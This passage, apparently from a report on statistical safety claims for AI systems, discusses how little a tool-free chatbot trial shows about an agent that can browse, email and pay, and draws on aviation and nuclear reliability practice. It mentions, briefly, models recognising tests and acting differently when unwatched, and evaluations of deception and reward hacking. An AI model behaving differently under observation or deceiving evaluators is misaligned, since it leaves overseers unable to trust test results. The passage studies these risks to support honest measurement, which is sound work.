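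Rare harms also take a long time to measure. To support a limit of one harm per million sessions by the rule of three, staff would have to check about three million sessions and find no harm. At five minutes per session, that would take 250,000 hours.

A gradual release limits harm but doesn't help the operator learn about it faster. If the operator gives the agent to 1% of users, the same harm rate affects one-hundredth as many people each day, but the operator also collects labels at one-hundredth the speed. Having a person approve each payment produces labels before harm occurs, so the operator can learn from harmful payments that the reviewer blocks as well as those that go through. But the reviewer has to recognise a bad payment from what the agent displays, and the rate of attempts is weak evidence of what the agent would do once nobody checks.

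## What can honestly be claimed

An operator has to tell users and regulators how safe the system is, whatever precautions it takes. Suppose again that 30% of sessions use the new tools and the rest are chats like those in the trial, where staff found no serious harm in 3,000 conversations. The table lists six kinds of claim, ordered from most to least informative about deployment.

| Claim | Model wording |
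|---|---|
| A rate in deployment | "With 95% confidence, the system did serious harm in at most 0.1% of sessions in April. Staff checked 3,000 of that month's sessions, chosen at random, and found no harm." |
| A rate for the covered part | "With 95% confidence, the system does serious harm in at most 0.1% of sessions without tools, which make up 70% of use. This limit does not apply to sessions with tools." |
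| A rate that depends on a named assumption | "If tools do not change how often the model does harm, the limit for all sessions is 0.1%. Nobody has tested this assumption." |
| A range | "The harm rate over all sessions is between 0% and 30.07%. The upper figure allows for harm in every session with tools." |
| A rate in the test only | "With 95% confidence, the harm rate in the trial was at most 0.1%. Current use differs from the trial." |
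| No number | "Staff have not measured how often the system does harm when it has tools." |

In this case, claiming a rate in deployment requires a new sample of live sessions. The other claims need only the trial data and the share of sessions with tools. The conditional claim gives a far lower limit than the range does, but it could be false even if staff made no mistakes. If the operator prints both limits together, readers can see that the 30-percentage-point difference depends on one untested assumption.

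| Claim | Evidence it needs | Result that rules it out |
|---|---|---|
| A rate in deployment | Labels from a random sample of deployment, or old labels with overlap, accurate weights and no conditional shift | For old labels, a domain classifier that is almost perfect on held-out inputs, or weights that average far from 1 |
| A rate for the covered part | A rule that recognises covered sessions, and an estimate of their share | A domain classifier that still separates trial from live sessions within the covered part |
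| A rate that depends on a named assumption | A reason to believe the assumption | Labelled cases that contradict it |
| A range | Limits on the outcome, and on the uncovered share | Full separation, which widens the range to 0–100% |
| A rate in the test only | A random sample from a described population, with reliable labels | Hand-picked or repetitive test cases, or harms that readers missed |
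| No number | None | None |

These results can rule a claim out but can't establish one, because a domain classifier or an effective sample size can look reassuring even when overlap is missing. If the model can recognise tests, this undermines any claim about deployment that relies on old labels, but not a claim about the trial itself.

### Rewriting the claim for the agent

If every session now uses tools, the trial covers none of them. The operator could replace its original claim with this:

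> In March, staff read 3,000 randomly chosen conversations from a trial of our chatbot and found no serious harm. With 95% confidence, the rate of serious harm in that trial was at most 0.1%. The agent uses the same model, but it can also browse the web, send email and make payments. No trial conversation involved these tools, so we do not know how often the agent does serious harm. Our software limits payments to $50 per session.

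The 0.1% figure is still true of the trial, and it may help someone comparing two models on the same conversations. If most readers are likely to remember only that figure, the operator should leave it out.

The operator may later use data from live agent sessions to claim a rate in deployment. If a person approved every payment in those sessions, the limit applies only to the agent with the approval step. Removing the step would require new evidence.

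### Precedents in safety engineering

Engineers who certify aircraft and nuclear reactors met this problem decades ago. A common requirement for civil aircraft was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) calculated how much testing it would take to show this for software. If an observer starts with no opinion about a program's reliability and then sees it run for some time without failing, they should give it an even chance of running for as long again. Showing a median time to failure of a billion hours would therefore take a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years.

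They also warned that a reliability figure applies only to a product in a particular environment, and that nobody knew how to convert it for another. Regulators responded to the limits of testing in different ways. Because no available method gave trustworthy results, aviation standards set no numerical requirement for software errors and relied on good practice and documentation. UK nuclear guidelines did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed more reliability had to get it from separate safety systems.

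Later work solved part of the conversion problem, for cases where only the mix of inputs changes. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, start from the international standard IEC 61508, which assumes that test inputs have the same distribution as inputs in operation. They divide the inputs into classes, each with its own fixed failure probability, and let the frequencies of the classes change. If nᵢ tests of class i found no failures, and the class makes up a share pᵢ of real use, then with confidence 1 − α the overall failure rate is at most

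ln(1/α) × (largest value of pᵢ/nᵢ).

In the medical example, 150 test conversations and a share of 20% give a limit of 3 × 0.2/150 = 0.4%, the same as the largest density ratio gave.

Their own example has 3,000 tests without a failure, but only six of them are in the rarest of five classes. The 95% limit is 0.1% if real use matches the tests. If the rare class grows from 0.2% of use to 10.2%, the exact limit rises to 4%. An operator who relied on the effective sample size would miss most of this increase. It is about 500 here, and the rule of three would then give a limit of 0.6%. An older formula by W. Ehrenberger amounts to the same calculation, and Bishop and Povyakalo show that it can give limits that are too low. (They print 0.2% for this example, apparently because they left out the factor of three.)

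With 300 more tests of the rare class, the limit stays below 0.23% as long as no class grows by more than 10 percentage points. With 300 more tests of every class, it stays at 0.1%. A class with no tests has to count as failing every time, so if 30% of sessions use untested tools, the limit is again 30.07%. The method also requires the failure probability within each class to stay the same.

Makers of self-driving cars limit the untested conditions by defining an operational design domain: the roads, speeds and weather in which the car is designed to drive itself. A claim about the covered part of deployment works the same way, but it protects users only if something keeps the system within that part. *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "deployment contract" for factory controllers that learn by trial and error. The contract specifies the operating conditions, the highest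 acceptable failure probability, the tolerated error rate of the approval procedure, and a conventional controller to use when the evidence is inconclusive. In simulations of papermaking and a chemical plant, 4.4% of the controllers the method approved were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best alternative. The guarantee applies only to the conditions in the contract. For the chatbot, a contract might name the model version and exclude tools, and software could pass any session outside those terms to a person.

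### What a report should disclose

In their work on dependable software, the US National Academies recommended making claims explicit and giving more prominence to assumptions about the environment the software runs in. Readers of a statistical claim about an AI system also need to know how the operator compared testing with deployment. The table shows what the agent's operator could disclose.

| Item | Entry for the agent |
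|---|---|
| How staff collected the data | A random sample of 3,000 conversations from a trial without tools in March |
| Type of limit and confidence level | Exact one-sided limit, 95% |
| Representation tested | Everything the model reads, including its list of tools |
| Domain classifier's held-out accuracy | 100% on 3,000 examples, and 50% in a control that compared two random halves of the trial |
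| Weights, before and after clipping | None, because the density ratio is zero for every trial conversation |
| Share of deployment covered | 0% |
| Whether the model recognised the trial as a test | Not measured |
| What would withdraw the claim | A second reader finds serious harm in the trial conversations |
| What would stop the deployment | A payment that the user did not authorise |

The last two entries differ because harm by the agent would not contradict a claim about the trial. An operator who claims a rate in deployment needs to name an event in deployment that would lead them to withdraw the claim, such as an alarm from sequential monitoring, a new tool or a change of model. An operator who uses weights should report the average weight, the largest weight, the effective sample size and the share of deployment that clipping removed.

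The way staff split the data also matters. In *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, Zhou and Wang (2026) studied systems that answer only when they are confident enough, with a certified limit on the error rate among those answers. The certificate allowed the error rate to exceed the limit in at most 10% of trials. In simulations that split calibration and test examples randomly, the error rate exceeded the limit in no more than 1% of trials. When the test examples came from groups absent from calibration, it did so in 9–30%.

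In tests on recordings of real machines, nearly all the failures came from valves. One version of the detector exceeded the error limit in 63% of the runs that had valves among the new machines and in none of the others. A more cautious threshold, based on the hardest calibration group, brought the error rate back within the limit in the simulations, but at one setting it cut the share of inputs the system answered from 62% to 2%. Zhou and Wang recommend that reports state how the data were split and include a random split as a control, so readers can distinguish the effect of a shift from a programming error.

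### Current practice at AI companies

OpenAI's deployment simulation comes closest to a claimed rate in deployment. Its forecasts are conditional on future use resembling past traffic, which OpenAI says may not hold after a major product change or the release of a new tool. Unlike most conditional claims, these forecasts come with a record of past errors, which could be stated alongside each forecast: "We expect 10 cases per 100,000 responses. Past forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, and one was wrong by a factor of 21."

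OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (published 3 December 2026) describes three approaches and where each falls short: fixed sets of tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing, in which auditors try to make the model misbehave. If a fixed set of tests is a random sample from a population of cases, it can support a claim about the failure rate in that population. Monitoring can support a claim about the failure rate in deployment, but only for the sessions it covers and the behaviours it detects. An audit can prove that a failure is possible, but the share of failures in an audit is not the rate users would experience, because auditors choose inputs that are likely to cause failures. OpenAI is also starting to track the gap between tests and production that Hsu and Arnesen measured, which readers need to know to infer anything about deployment from a test.

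Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) resembles a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It states its conclusions in words, rating severe, widespread and undiscovered misalignment as "very unlikely" in the models it covers. The four arguments for this rating draw on earlier models, experience with deliberately adversarial training, the actual training process and the alignment assessment, and each supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

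Whether four such arguments together justify "very unlikely" depends on whether they could all fail for the same reason. Suppose each would miss a real problem 30% of the time. If the misses are independent, all four would miss it 0.8% of the time, but if they share a blind spot, the figure could be as high as 30%. A model's ability to recognise tests might create such a blind spot, and Anthropic says in the report's limitations that this ability may be more common than it believes.

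Verbal ratings avoid false precision, but they are hard to check. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the rated risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment rose from "very low" to "low" after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations increased the company's uncertainty. Readers can't tell whether the estimated risk doubled or rose a hundredfold. A company could make such ratings easier to check by stating in advance which kinds of incident would change them.

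OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case much like that of the chatbot released as an agent. During limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, the company saw new kinds of failure that its pre-release tests had missed. It paused access, built new tests from the failures, improved the model's alignment and added monitoring of whole sessions before restoring limited access. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* (September 2026) explains how the company will disclose such problems, and was published with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour. Reports like these show that a failure can happen, but readers can estimate its rate only if the reports also state how many sessions were searched.

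Outside reviewers may be able to check whether the tests are informative. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from the research organisation Transluce, describes a six-week review agreed in November 2026. The review examines how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviours such as deception and reward hacking, and Transluce plans to share its conclusions with OpenAI and the public.

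### Would these standards forbid nearly every claim?

The standards would forbid an operator from claiming nearly any deployment rate for a new kind of system before release. A competitor who prints the old 0.1% will therefore look safer. But the standards don't restrict release, and they still allow the weaker claims. More testing can also support a stronger claim when the test includes at least a few examples of each kind of input. In Bishop and Povyakalo's example, 10% more tests cut the limit from 4% to about 0.2%.

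An AI company that gives up an unsupported number could replace it with a list of completed procedures, which may not provide enough assurance either. Littlewood and Strigini made this criticism of the aviation standards, where good practice and documentation fell far short of the assurance the application required.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, give a company three honest options: deploy with limited confidence, decide not to deploy, or work to a less strict requirement, at least at first. They regard choosing a less strict requirement as a social and political decision about acceptable risk, which should not depend on overstating the technical evidence.

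### Do regulators need a number?

A regulator may need a number to set a threshold or compare products, but that need does not make the number measurable. Littlewood and Strigini noted that by 2011 the protection system of a proposed UK reactor was required to fail at most once in a billion demands. This was 100 times stricter than the requirement for the Sizewell B reactor 20 years earlier, and methods of checking had not improved to match. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* describes a similar problem in IEC 61508, which recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

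Reporting an unsupported number can do more damage than reporting none, because other people use it in their own calculations. A bank that applied the chatbot's 0.1% to a million agent sessions would prepare for at most 1,000 harmful ones, although the data are consistent with all of them being harmful.

The regulator can instead ask for numbers that the operator can support, such as the share of deployment covered, the upper end of the range, or how many live sessions staff must check before a wider release. It can also ask for a limit on losses, such as the $50 cap on payments per session, or set the lowest failure rate that anyone may assume, as the UK nuclear guidelines did.

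Littlewood and Strigini want to keep using probabilities. Some practitioners they respect think that demanding probabilities for design faults tempts people into self-delusion. Littlewood and Strigini reply that a probabilistic argument can also show how little reason there is for confidence, which they consider a benefit.

### Using evidence that is not statistical

Operators usually know more about a model than their test results show. They may have inspected its internals, released similar models before or asked experts to review the design. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) expect expert judgement to remain part of such claims, because much of the uncertainty comes from incomplete knowledge. But an operator should not use this additional evidence to raise a confidence level from,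 say, 95% to 99%. The 95% describes how often a sampling procedure gives a correct limit. An expert's opinion has no comparable error rate unless someone has checked many of that expert's past opinions.

Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper describes a way to show how much a safety estimate depends on judgement. A reviewer estimates the probability that an assumption is true, and the calculation assumes the system always fails if it is false. Suppose the reviewer is 90% sure that the agent's harm rate is at most 0.1%, like the chatbot's. The expected harm rate is then at most 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 100%, or about 10.1%. To lower this bound to 0.2%, the reviewer would have to be 99.9% sure.

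A record of past successes seldom justifies near-certainty. If all n of a company's earlier products met a requirement, an observer with no prior opinion should assign a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) to the next one meeting it. Eight successful releases give 90%, and reaching 99.9% would take 998. The formula also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, which is doubtful for the company's first agent with a payment tool.

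Judgement can still support a decision to release the agent, because that decision also depends on how severe the harm could be and whether the operator could undo it. The operator might explain its decision like this:

> We do not know how often the agent does serious harm. We are releasing it to 1,000 customers because our software caps payments at $50 per session and our staff can reverse any payment within a day. Two of the three outside experts who reviewed the design supported the release, and one advised against it.

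A reader can check the cap and the reversals separately and decide how much weight to give the experts. The reader can also see that the argument has a gap, because neither the cap nor the reversals would limit the harm from an email.
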